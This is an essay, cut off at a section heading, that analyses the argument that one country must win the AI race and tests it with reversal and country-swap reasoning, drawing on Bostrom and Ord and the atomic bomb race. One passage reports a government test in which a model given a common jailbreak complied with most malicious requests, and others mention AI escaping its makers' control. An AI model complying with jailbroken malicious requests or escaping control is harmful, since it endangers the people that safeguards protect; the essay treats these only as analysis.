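# Reversal and symmetry tests for the argument that one country must win the AI race

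## The argument that one country must reach powerful AI first

According to the race argument, a particular country should reach powerful artificial intelligence before any other, and should then keep or widen its lead. In the best-known version, that country is the United States, alone or leading an alliance of democracies, and the rival is China. Technology executives, former officials and the White House have made the case in essays, testimony and policy papers. US administrations of both parties have used it, one to justify restricting chip sales to China and the next to argue against AI regulation.

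A reader in Brazil or Kenya might ask why it matters whether the United States or China reaches powerful AI first. Appeals to American or Chinese greatness give that reader no reason to prefer either country. The more careful writers answer with claims that the reader can examine as well as anyone. These claims concern what very capable AI would do for its owner, how the rival will behave, and how each country governs itself and builds its AI.

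### Five premises and an assumption

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The race argument starts from the assumption that it is years rather than generations away. Five premises then lead to the conclusion. "We" means whichever country makes the argument.

1. The advantage premise: whoever first has superintelligence gains dominance over everyone else.
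2. The rival premise: the rival country will race whatever we do, and no agreement can bind it.
3. The lead premise: a long lead gives the leading country time to be careful.
4. The government premise: the rival's political system would put powerful AI to worse use.
5. The safety premise: the rival's developers and regulators are less careful, so its AI is more likely to escape control.

Therefore we should get there first and stay ahead.

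If the advantage premise is true, coming second is intolerable, and the rival premise rules out both countries slowing down together. Racing towards a technology that might escape its makers' control still sounds reckless. The lead premise is meant to answer this objection, since it holds that a country far enough ahead can slow down without losing its lead. These three premises give the Brazilian reader no reason to favour either country, because a strategist in Beijing could make the same argument about Washington. The argument therefore depends on the government premise and the safety premise to single out one country.

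Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, stated the argument most fully in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, presented a version in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) and a darker one in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Anthropic followed with a policy paper, *2028* (2026). The official American statement of the argument is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025).

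These writers use different terms for the AI they expect. Aschenbrenner writes of superintelligence and of AGI, artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that matches people at essentially all cognitive tasks. Amodei prefers "powerful AI", by which he means a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It could work alone for days or weeks, and its owner could run millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. In January 2026 he thought it might be one or two years away, or considerably further. Anthropic expects transformative systems by 2028.

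The argument depends more than it seems to on the assumption that superintelligence is near. Its central policy is export controls, which are government limits on what companies may sell abroad, in this case advanced chips and the machines that make them. Amodei thinks that China is several years behind in producing such chips in quantity, and that the critical period will very likely fall within those years. If superintelligence were thirty years off, China would have time to build its own chip industry, and a lead won in 2026 might matter little.

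### What the essays claim

Aschenbrenner illustrates the advantage premise with the Gulf War, in which a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 deaths, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 on the Iraqi side. He argues that superintelligence would put billions of automated scientists to work on weapons and compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years would then give as large a military advantage as the coalition had in 1991. He thinks this lead would probably overcome even nuclear deterrence, because better sensors could find submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors. If AI improved fast enough by doing its own research, a process he calls an intelligence explosion, a lead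 of a few months might be enough.

Amodei is less sure about the nuclear deterrent. He writes only that nobody can be confident it would hold, and that the stakes are too high to find out. He worries mainly about a feedback loop in which each generation of AI helps design the next, so the leading country pulls further ahead. In a June 2026 essay, he compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines.

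Aschenbrenner's version of the rival premise is a forecast. In 2024 he thought the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) had not yet grasped what was coming, but he expected it to "wake up" as AI revenues and data centres grew, and then to make an extraordinary effort to catch up. He calls a safety treaty fanciful. The United States and the Soviet Union could cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building a few more would have gained either side little. But a country that secretly ran a crash AI programme, he argues, could gain a decisive edge within months, and the fear that the other side would do so might break any agreement.

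Amodei reaches the same conclusion more briefly, arguing that if every company in the democracies stopped developing powerful AI, authoritarian countries would continue. He sees no means of enforcement that could change their minds. He makes one partial exception, for biological weapons, because dictators do not want mass bioterrorism either. Tarun Chhabra, a former White House adviser who had moved to Anthropic, stated the premise more bluntly in written testimony to a Senate committee in December 2025, saying that the CCP wants "run-the-table dominance" and does not seek coexistence (Chhabra, 2025). China specialists dispute this reading of Beijing's aims.

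The lead premise depends on an unsolved technical problem. Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend, and none of these writers thinks it is finished. Aschenbrenner imagines that the leading country might have to pause for six months during the intelligence explosion to make sure its systems are aligned. A country with a two-year lead would still be 18 months ahead after the pause, but one with a two-month lead would be four months behind, so he expects it would not pause at all. Amodei likewise describes the lead as a buffer that democracies can "spend" on care. Anthropic adds that in a close race, firms would release models without prudent testing and governments would hesitate to make rules for fear of falling behind. Its target is a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

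Amodei acknowledges that building AI carefully is in real tension with staying ahead of the autocracies. He proposes to gain the buffer mainly by slowing the rival through export controls, so that the leader need not speed up as much. His 2024 essay put more weight on speed. It proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its chip supply, scale up quickly and block its adversaries' access to the same resources.

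All of this would matter less if the two governments would use the technology in the same way. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both support the government premise by pointing to repression. Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Aschenbrenner describes a robotic army and police that would never refuse, and lie detection good enough to find every dissenter. The result would be lock-in, a state in which nobody can remove one set of rulers or values. He wants a system that can correct its mistakes because he does not know what the right values are, and he says his fear does not come from a belief that American values are better. He cites the CCP's camps for Uyghurs, its suppression of Hong Kong and its everyday mass surveillance as evidence. Anthropic also cites Xinjiang, where the security agencies combine facial recognition, biometric records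 and the monitoring of communications.

Amodei ranks the CCP first among the actors he fears and democracies that are competitive in AI second. He includes democracies because AI tools need so few operators that a government could bypass the safeguards that normally stop its army and spies from turning on its own citizens. He wants democracies to use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, and he rejects domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright.

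The safety premise gets the least space in these texts. *Situational Awareness* raises it mainly to argue that a rival willing to take less care could overtake a careful leader. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cites a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, in which a DeepSeek model given a common jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. Anthropic also objects that Chinese developers often publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which lets anyone remove the safeguards. This evidence mostly concerns misuse by people and bears only indirectly on whether an AI would escape its makers' control.

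### Dominance or rules

Proponents of the argument agree more on its conclusion than on what winning would mean. For Aschenbrenner, it means military supremacy followed by a bargain. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for rules against the spread of dangerous AI. In 2024, Amodei wanted more. His coalition would use the threat of its military superiority and the offer of AI's benefits until its adversaries found it better to give up competing with democracies. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when liberal democracy seemed to have won. The two proposals would look different to a Chinese official, because Aschenbrenner's leaves the CCP in power at home, while Amodei hopes that freely flowing information will in time tilt every country towards democracy.

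Anthropic writes more about rules and norms. It expects the countries where the best systems are built to shape how everyone develops and uses AI, and it wants elected governments to have that responsibility. It also warns against the word "race", which suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good, and expects a continuing contest for advantage. But the same paper describes global AI leadership as largely "a race for compute", meaning computing power, and urges policymakers to lock in a lead while they can. Still, the difference from Aschenbrenner's account matters for the advantage premise. In a continuing contest, being second in 2028 is a serious handicap but perhaps a recoverable one, whereas on his account it could be final.

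The White House, by contrast, uses the word "race" in the full title of its *AI Action Plan*, *Winning the Race*. In the plan's opening statement, President Trump calls it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance. The reason given on the government's web page for the plan is that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap the economic and security benefits. The plan's first lines, quoted by Asia Times, compare the contest to the space race. Just Security reports that the plan also accuses China of interfering in international codes of conduct for AI in ways that run against "American values". This appeal to American values is narrower than Amodei and Aschenbrenner's appeal to democracy, and it offers less to readers who are not American.

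They also disagree about how to win. Part of the Trump administration and the chipmaker Nvidia hold that America wins when the world, including Chinese customers, runs on American technology. Amodei compares this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings. The plan promotes exports of American AI but, according to the legal blog CM Trade Law, also aims to deny foreign adversaries the most advanced chips.

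### How far apart the two countries are

The newest detailed figures are Anthropic's, from May 2026. Anthropic is an interested party because it competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for stricter controls. It estimated that the best American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, but called such estimates uncertain. At the end of 2026, the gap is still months. The hardware gap is far larger. According to an analysis of company roadmaps that Anthropic cites, Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker, will produce 4% as much total processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

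The gap in chips is 25 to one, but the gap in models is only a matter of months. Anthropic credits Chinese talent for some of China's progress in models and otherwise blames smuggling, the use of American chips in data centres in Southeast Asia, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Some of the mismatch also comes from measuring the chips Huawei and Nvidia manufacture rather than those each country's developers can use. Chip counts also leave out other Chinese strengths, such as electricity. Aschenbrenner noted in 2024 that in a decade China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total.

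The lead of 12 to 24 months is therefore a goal rather than a description of the current gap. On the available figures, the United States' lead is closer to the two months Aschenbrenner feared than to the two years he wanted.

### Who promoted the argument, and what a motive proves

The AI policy publication Transformer traced the argument's lobbying history in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026). Its account begins in 2017, when China's State Council announced the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restrictions on American firms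 would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

Military suppliers had more direct reasons to make this argument. Palantir and Scale AI pressed the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. Transformer reports that in the same period Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale won a deal worth $249 million. In 2021, a government commission called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, led the commission, and many of its members came from industry. The Biden administration imposed sweeping chip controls in October 2022.

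Investors and AI developers later used the argument to oppose regulation. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models, and told voters that the bill would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission on the AI Action Plan, including as a reason to relax copyright limits on training data. Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after publishing his essay. The fund now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, mostly in energy companies, chips and data centres.

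Anthropic also has a stake, since controls that keep chips from Chinese developers hold back its competitors. The critic, Transformer, discloses that its own main funder, Coefficient Giving, is among the organisations it names. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving paid for research institutes that helped shape the Biden administration's thinking.

None of this shows that the argument is wrong. A locksmith who warns of burglars profits from the warning, but it may still be true. Who profits does not affect whether a two-year lead would leave time for a six-month pause. Companies with money at stake also use the argument to support opposite policies. Anthropic cites competition with China as a reason to keep chips out of the country, and Nvidia cites it as a reason to send them there. A reader who rejected every claim with money behind it would have to reject both policies.

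Motives matter when a claim rests on the speaker's word. Outsiders cannot easily check what a company says about the strength of a rival's models or about what it has seen in its own unreleased systems, so a financial interest is a good reason to want a second source. Motives also help explain why the argument is so familiar in Washington. That familiarity is weak evidence for the argument, because people with contracts to win would have repeated it whether or not it was true.

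Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and a fierce opponent of the argument, discusses self-interest only briefly in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He remarks that tobacco and oil companies also found inventive arguments against regulation, and says the question of self-interest deserves a separate analysis. The rest of his case is that both countries would lose the race, because nobody yet knows how to control the AI that the winner would build.

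## The reversal test and the country swap

Swapping the two countries is a more direct check on the race argument than asking who profits from it, which does not show whether the argument is sound. Someone who accepts the argument for the United States can ask whether they would also accept it for China and, if not, what makes the difference. People often call this a reversal test. The name comes from a 2006 philosophy paper, but the test in that paper checks for a different bias and works differently.

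### Worse in both directions

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord asked why so many people thought it would be bad to enhance human intelligence, even by a safe and affordable method. They suspected status quo bias, which they define as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo.

Bostrom and Ord had experimental grounds for their suspicion. In one study, researchers offered Californian electricity customers six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers who already had very reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group was used to. In that second group, 58.3% kept their unreliable service and 5.8% chose the more reliable one. In another experiment, about 90% of students who had been given a mug or a chocolate bar at random declined to exchange it. Bostrom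 and Ord admit that a single study can usually be given an innocent explanation. The students, for example, may have grown fond of their mugs, which is not an error. But fondness can't justify a judgement about what would be best for everyone, because such a judgement is supposed to reflect more than the judge's likings.

Critics of cognitive enhancement feared that cleverer people would get bored more easily, invent more dangerous weapons or oppress everyone else. Bostrom and Ord asked them whether it would be good to lower human intelligence, if someone could do so safely. Most critics would surely say no. They would then have to believe that either a small increase or a small decrease in intelligence would make the world worse.

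Let V(x) be the overall goodness of the consequences when some quantity, such as average intelligence, has the value x. The present value is a local optimum if V is at least as high there as at every nearby value. A critic who rejects both a small increase and a small decrease is claiming that the present value is a local optimum. This is a strange position because local optima are the peaks on a graph of V, and a curve usually has few peaks compared with its number of points. Almost everywhere else the curve slopes, so a small change in one direction would improve the consequences.

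The reversal test applies when someone thinks that changing a parameter (a quantity that can vary) would have bad consequences overall. The test is to consider changing it in the opposite direction. If that also seems bad, "the onus is on those who reach these conclusions" to explain why no change in the parameter would improve our position. If they cannot, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

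How surprising a peak would be depends on how the parameter got its current value. Kahane and Savulescu make this point about the natural levels of human capacities in *Normal Human Variation* (2015). Evolution, environment and social pressure set those levels, but not according to what people value. Even if the levels aren't random, it would be a coincidence if they were the best ones. If a careful designer had chosen them, a peak would be far less surprising.

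Some opponents of enhancement pass the test. The philosopher Michael Sandel argues that parents should stay open to whatever children they get. He seems to think that parents already exert too much influence over their children's traits, so he would welcome a reduction. The US President's Council on Bioethics was in a weaker position. In *Beyond Therapy*, a report on using biotechnology to improve human beings, it worried about much longer lives but said that it would not favour shorter ones. It also denied that the present lifespan was ideal, and did not pursue the subject further.

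### Four replies and a poisoned water supply

Bostrom and Ord consider four ways in which an opponent of enhancement might meet the burden of proof.

An opponent can appeal to evolution. If a larger or smaller heart had served our ancestors better, natural selection would probably have produced one, so the present ratio of heart to body may well be optimal. Bostrom and Ord accept this argument for hearts but reject it for intelligence. Modern life rewards abstract reasoning more than life on the savanna did. Larger brains used to require more food when food was scarce and make birth more dangerous, but supermarkets and caesarean sections have reduced both problems. Evolution may also have failed to produce improvements that required several mutations at once. Above all, natural selection favors traits that help people leave descendants, and those traits don't necessarily help people live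 well.

Another reply is that the difficulty of the transition can justify rejecting a change, even if the present value isn't the best. Few people doubt that the metric system is better than American units, but the United States may still be right to keep its own because switching would be so expensive. The reply is strong against a proposal to make everyone four inches taller, since clothes, cars and doorways fit people of the present height and extra inches bring no obvious benefit. For intelligence, Bostrom and Ord answer that schools and tax codes would need adjusting only once, while the gains would be permanent.

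A critic may also say that the change is too risky. But uncertainty includes the chance that the change will turn out better than expected, so it is a reason to keep the status quo only if the expected losses exceed the expected gains. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to raise its intelligence to the modern level. Its members could have imagined some of the dangers, but hardly benefits such as literature or medicine.

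The last reply comes from person-affecting ethics, which holds that we should benefit people who exist or will exist anyway, but have no general duty to create people with better lives. On this view, it may not matter that enhanced people would live better if they would be different people. Bostrom and Ord answer that nobody thinks it harmless to make oneself slightly stupider by eating lead paint. If a small loss is bad for an existing person, a small gain should be good for that person, unless they are already at exactly the right level.

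To answer all of these replies at once, they propose a double reversal test. Suppose a poison that will cause mild brain damage enters the water supply, and nobody can remove it. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that would permanently raise intelligence by just enough to offset the damage, and almost everyone would agree to use it. Years later the poison is about to disappear. If people do nothing, they will be cleverer than they were before the accident. Should they put fresh poison in the water to prevent this?

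It would be absurd to poison the water again. But a population that lets the poison disappear ends up in the same state as one that used the therapy without ever having been poisoned. If the first outcome is good, there is a strong case that the second is too. In the general form of the test, one asks whether it would be right to offset a natural change in the parameter, and then whether to undo that intervention once the natural change went away. Someone who answers yes and then no has favoured the status quo both times, but has also accepted the higher value of the parameter. Bostrom and Ord think this answer already allows for transition costs, risk and similar considerations, because a person who thought them decisive would have wanted to poison the water.

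### Clarke's objections

The test became popular with philosophers, but Steve Clarke argued in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (2016) that they were relying on it too readily. He thinks its wording needs to change and that it is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord supposed. He also thinks they left the burden of proof unclear and missed a way of meeting it.

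Bostrom and Ord's own text gives some support to the complaints about wording. Under their definition, opponents must explain why changing the parameter cannot improve our position. Yet they accept the answer of a person who keeps American units because of the switching costs, and that person can admit that metric units would be better in themselves. They also vary in what they infer when someone fails the test. In the definition, failure gives us reason to suspect bias, but a few pages later the "indictment" of bias stands against anyone who has no answer. The argument about peaks supports suspicion at most, since a person may be right that we are on a peak without being able to say why.

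The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a view that may offer another way to meet the burden. He held that we have reason to preserve valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something somewhat better. People who keep an old town square for this reason openly prefer the status quo, and they deny that this is irrational.

The test's limits matter most for comparing countries. Bostrom and Ord restrict it to continuous parameters and say its verdict is less definite for large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a peak. Clarke also doubts their use of *Australopithecus*. With modern intelligence, its members would probably have lived longer, but he sees no good reason to think they would have been happier. He had found no published work by a philosopher that applied the double reversal test.

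### A country is not a quantity

Nothing in the race argument corresponds to a little more or a little less China. The two countries are alternatives with no scale running between them, so there is no curve and no peak, and the reasoning that gives Bostrom and Ord's test its force has nothing to work on. (The length of a country's lead is a quantity, and the reversal test does apply to that.)

The country swap tests for a different fault too. It tests for in-group bias, which means judging the same act or claim more kindly when it comes from one's own group, rather than status quo bias. A person who wants the United States to win may care nothing for the status quo and may hope that AI will transform everything. In a country swap, people arouse suspicion by giving different verdicts on what looks like the same claim, whereas in the reversal test they arouse it by giving the same verdict on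 both changes.

The two tests came to share a name online. In *Reversal Tests in Argument and Debate* (2019), posted on the discussion forum LessWrong, Davis Kingsley recommended asking whether one would still find an argument acceptable if the other side used it. Kingsley suggested asking this about easy dismissals of an opponent and attacks on locally unpopular people and organisations. A commenter objected that this was not what Bostrom and Ord had meant. Kingsley replied that the fundamental move was fairly similar, but agreed that another name might have been better. A year later, LessWrong's topic page, *Reversal Test*, defined the term in the strict sense and listed Kingsley's post underneath.

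Kingsley's question is good but imprecise. The other side differs from one's own in many ways, and someone who rejects an argument when the other side makes it may be reacting to any of them.

### Three swaps

A reader can swap the names, properties, or positions of the countries in a race argument. The names are the United States, China, and substitutes such as America or Beijing. A property is anything true of one country that could in principle be true of another, such as holding competitive elections or running mass surveillance. The positions are which country is ahead in AI and by how much.

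For example, Anthropic writes at the start of its policy paper *2028* that the United States and its allies must "stay ahead of authoritarian governments like the Chinese Communist Party".

| Swap | What changes | The sentence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Names only | The two names change places. Every other word, and the world, stays as it is. | China and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments like that of the United States. |
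| Names and properties | The names change places, and the reader imagines that the United States is a one-party state and China a democracy. | A democratic China and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments like the one-party state in Washington. |
| Positions | Each country keeps its name and its government. China is now ahead and the United States behind. | The United States and its allies, now behind, must overtake authoritarian governments like the CCP. |

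The first new sentence fails because it calls the United States "authoritarian". The United States chooses its national government in competitive elections and China does not. The failure shows that the original sentence contains an asymmetric premise, one that depends on a factual difference between the countries, and identifies that difference. The failure is not evidence of bias. A reader can then check the fact and ask whether it matters as much as the writer thinks.

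Other claims remain about as plausible when the country names are swapped. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* examines a thesis about AI that would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. The thesis is that developing such AI gives the United States its best chance of making its own values prevail, however rivals react. This is about as plausible if China replaces the United States, so the premise is symmetric. It may be true, and it may interest an American, but it gives someone in Brazil no reason to prefer either country.

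A third possibility is that the reader rejects the new sentence even though it is as well supported as the old one. In that case, in-group bias becomes a serious suspicion.

Swapping the country names sometimes raises a question that only a specialist can answer. Anthropic also writes that if a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a model like its own Mythos Preview, which can find and combine software vulnerabilities by itself, the CCP would have had first access to it. Whether Washington would likewise have first access to an American laboratory's model depends partly on what each country's law requires. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese AI, sees some validity in Anthropic's claim because China has rules on reporting software vulnerabilities that might apply to AI laboratories. But he cites a study that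 found it unclear whom the rules cover, and that found Chinese researchers still contributing to vulnerability disclosures. The asymmetry may be real, but it is less certain than the paper suggests.

### Exchanging governments and positions

In the second swap, the descriptions move with the names. The sentence is coherent again, and a writer whose concern is the form of government should accept it. Anthropic is committed to accepting it, because the paper also states the concern without naming a country, as one about "any powerful authoritarian political systems" that have frontier AI. The paper gives a separate reason for focusing on the CCP: China is the only country besides the United States with well-resourced laboratories near the frontier.

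A writer who would not want a democratic China to lead a one-party America has some reason besides democracy. It may be loyalty, or it may be a property the writer left out, such as having treaty allies who would share in the country's lead. To find out, the writer can add the missing property to the argument, swap it between the countries along with the others, and ask the question again. If the writer still objects after swapping every relevant property, the objection depends only on which country leads.

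This swap has a practical weakness, which is that writers can easily say they would support a democratic China, and nobody can check. The imagined world is also hard to specify, because a China with generations of free elections behind it would have a different economy, different allies and perhaps different borders. The swap is most useful when the reader switches only the properties used in the argument and treats the answer as a check on the argument's logic. It tells us much less about what the writer would do.

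Swapping the two countries' positions tests why a lead is wanted. In *2028*, Anthropic wants a large American lead both to keep authoritarian governments from setting the rules for AI and to avoid a neck-and-neck race that would discourage careful testing. While the United States is ahead, both reasons favour the same policy. Now suppose that China is 18 months ahead. The first reason favours closing the gap, but the second counts against it, because closing the gap would create a neck-and-neck race. A writer then has to decide which reason matters more, which the argument in its present form doesn't show. *2028* treats China overtaking America as an authoritarian triumph, so the first reason would presumably take priority.

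Status quo bias can still enter here, since someone might favour an American lead partly because America leads now. Philosophers have applied a similar swap to Robert Nozick's experience machine, a device that would give its user a lifetime of pleasant illusions. Most people say they would not plug in. Adam Kolber and Joshua Greene each suggested asking people to imagine they were already plugged in and say whether they would leave. If people would neither plug in nor leave, their refusal to plug in may partly reflect a reluctance to change anything.

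### The race for the atomic bomb

The swap would be a bad test if it made every claim that "we must get there first" look like prejudice, because some such claims have been reasonable. The obvious example is the wartime claim that the Allies had to build the atomic bomb before Nazi Germany did.

In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (March 1940), Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, explained to the British government how an atomic bomb could work. They thought it quite possible that nobody in Germany had yet had the idea. But if Germany had the bomb or was going to have it, they argued, no shelter would protect people on a large scale, and the most effective reply would be to threaten retaliation with a similar bomb. They therefore wanted Britain to start production as fast as possible, even if it never intended to use the bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist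 in Liverpool, reasoned the same way. In an interview held by the National Security Archive, he recalled that he wanted a bomb only so that the threat of retaliation would stop Hitler from using one.

The deterrence argument still holds if we swap only the countries' names. A German physicist who feared a British bomb could have made the same case for a German one. Because this argument was symmetric, it could not show that Britain's possession of the bomb would be better than Germany's.

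The argument for a British bomb rested on differences between the two countries' properties. Germany's ruler was conquering Europe and persecuting its Jews. If those facts had been true of Britain, and Germany had been a parliamentary democracy fighting for survival, the same reasoning would have favoured a German bomb. We have unusually good evidence that the physicists would have agreed, because several of them were working against the country of their birth. Peierls was born in Berlin, and Albert Einstein, who in 1939 signed the letter urging President Roosevelt to act, was born in Ulm. A preference for one's own nation cannot explain why German-born scientists wanted Germany to lose. This race argument passes the second swap easily because it depended far more on the countries' properties than on their names.

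It still rested on a false belief, because Germany decided against a crash programme in June 1942. According to Haydn Belfield's *Are you really in a race?*, German experts expected a bomb to take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and the armaments industry needed the materials and workers elsewhere. The physicist Werner Heisenberg also could not rule out that a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. The American project went on to spend 0.4% of national income in its peak year. Belfield thinks it plausible that the project brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade, and he says the Soviet Union caught up quickly because it spied on the project.

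The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022), which Belfield wrote with Christian Ruhl, concludes that the scientists were "surely right" to start in 1942, given how little they knew about the German programme. Better intelligence might have changed that conclusion, but swapping the countries could not have, because the error was about what one particular government was doing and only information about that government could correct it.

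Rotblat did change his mind when the information changed. *Rotblat Account* describes a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, remarked that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, but thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day in the war against Hitler, and the remark felt to him like a betrayal. By the end of the year it was clear that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. His reason for joining no longer held, so he left.

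Most of his colleagues stayed. Some told him they wanted to see whether the calculations were right, and others said the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan. Some feared for their careers. *The Early Days of Pugwash*, in Physics Today, records that work continued at the same pace even after Hitler's defeat. Groves already saw the Soviet Union as the rival in Germany's place. The evidence about Hitler could not justify racing the Soviets, which would have required separate evidence about Soviet aims and progress.

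In the memorandum, Frisch and Peierls also expected their own side to show restraint. The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* quotes their remark that the danger to civilians "may make it unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country". Five years after the memorandum, the United States, Britain's closest ally, dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Whether or not that decision was right, the expected restraint did not bind the democracy that built the weapon. A claim that one's own country would behave better is also a claim about properties, and it needs as much checking as a claim about the rival.

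The mistake has also happened with the countries swapped. Belfield writes that in the 1970s Soviet leaders assumed the United States would cheat on the treaty banning biological weapons, and partly for that reason secretly built the largest bioweapons programme in history. President Nixon had in fact shut down the American programme. An official in Moscow and a physicist in Liverpool could both overestimate a rival for similar reasons, even though they lived under very different governments.

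The example of Britain and Germany in 1940 shows that a large enough difference in properties can justify wanting one side to be first. How much the United States and China differ today, and how closely China resembles the Germany of 1940, are questions of evidence. Britain was already at war with a state that was invading its neighbours, while the United States and China are at peace and trade with each other.

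### Hare's rule, "you do it too", and false equivalence

The country swap has a precedent in ethics. The British philosopher R. M. Hare argued, most fully in *Freedom and Reason* (1963), that moral judgements are universalizable. Anyone who says that a person ought to do something must say the same about everyone in a relevantly similar situation, even when they would be on the receiving end themselves. The principle behind the judgement may mention debts, promises or governments, but not proper names. In Hare's example, a man wants to send his debtor to prison, as the law allows, but also owes money to a third person. If he says he ought to imprison his debtor, he must accept that his own creditor ought to imprison him.

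The second swap is close to Hare's requirement and related to John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose rules without knowing who they will be. But Hare's requirement applies to judgements about what people ought to do, and much of the race argument consists of forecasts, such as the claim that China will race whatever the United States does. A reader can swap the countries in a forecast without making a moral judgement. Hare also wanted people to imagine having the other person's desires as well as their place, whereas a reader can carry out all three swaps without imagining what a Chinese official wants.

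Failing Hare's requirement also doesn't make an argument worthless. An American who says only "I want my country to win" has made no moral claim, so there is nothing to universalize. Someone could adopt the principle that everybody should favour their own country. That principle contains no names and meets the requirement, but it supports the Chinese effort as much as the American one.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee that a position is decent, either. Hare worried about the fanatic, such as a Nazi who is consistent because he is so devoted to his ideal that he would agree to his own death if he turned out to be Jewish. Swapping the roles can expose a double standard, but it can't show that a standard applied equally to everyone is a good one.

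The reply "you do it too" resembles these tests but is cruder. When Anthropic cites surveillance in Xinjiang, a critic may answer that American agencies have spied on Americans. If the critic means only that Anthropic has no right to complain, the reply changes the subject from what China does to who may criticise it. The blog Slate Star Codex calls this "meta-debating", arguing over whether someone in the debate has broken the rules, and counts it among the most common things people do when they argue. But if the race argument includes the claim that democracies do not turn surveillance on their own citizens, the American example is evidence against that claim. It then matters how extensive the surveillance was and whether courts or voters stopped it.

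False equivalence is the mistake of concluding that two things are alike because the same words describe both. For example, both governments say they need AI for national defence, but this could be true for one and a pretext for the other. A careful swap guards against this mistake because whoever performs it must list the differences between the countries before swapping them. Someone who performs only the first swap, and stops as soon as the new sentence sounds familiar, is likely to make the mistake.

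Critics of the race argument should also apply the country swap to their own claims. Someone who calls an American military AI programme reckless and a similar Chinese one defensive needs to explain the difference, just as Aschenbrenner and Amodei do.

### What a failed swap proves

Suppose a writer accepts an argument for an American lead but rejects its conclusion for China, even after swapping every property the argument mentions between the two countries. The stated premises are the same in both cases, so something unstated must explain why the verdicts differ.

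Failing the country swap shows only that the argument depends on an unstated factor. The conclusion may still be true. The factor may be national feeling, or it may be a real difference between the countries that the writer never put into words. Suspicion of bias should grow each time the writer has a chance to name the difference and doesn't.

The failure also does not show which of the two verdicts to give up. *One Man's Modus Ponens*, an essay by the writer Gwern, explains that when a valid argument leads to a conclusion someone finds unacceptable, logic permits that person either to accept it anyway or to reject a premise. An American who would not grant a democratic China the right to dominate everyone else might decide to grant it after all, or might decide that no country should have it, including the United States. The method does not favour either answer, though people often assume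 that the swap leads to the second.

A claim can pass the country swap, showing no national bias, and still be wrong. Anthropic expects that when a model gains a new military ability, such as finding targets without human help, the government that controls the model could field that ability "in weeks, not years". This claim applies to any government, so swapping the countries doesn't change it. Ding disputes it on historical grounds. He found that electricity took decades to change military power, and did so mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He allows that AI could spread faster if it begins to improve itself, but he expects organisations to need time to adapt even then. If he is right about the pace, Anthropic has overestimated how much a short lead would help either country.

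## Experiments that change only which country is named

A reader who swaps the countries in an argument has already read the original, so the two verdicts are not independent. Someone who notices what the exercise is for may make the second verdict match the first. Experimenters can avoid this by randomly assigning each person to read only one version. The groups are then alike on average, so a large gap between their answers must come from the country's name or from what people associate with it. Research on national double standards began in the Cold War, with less controlled methods.

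### Americans and Russians

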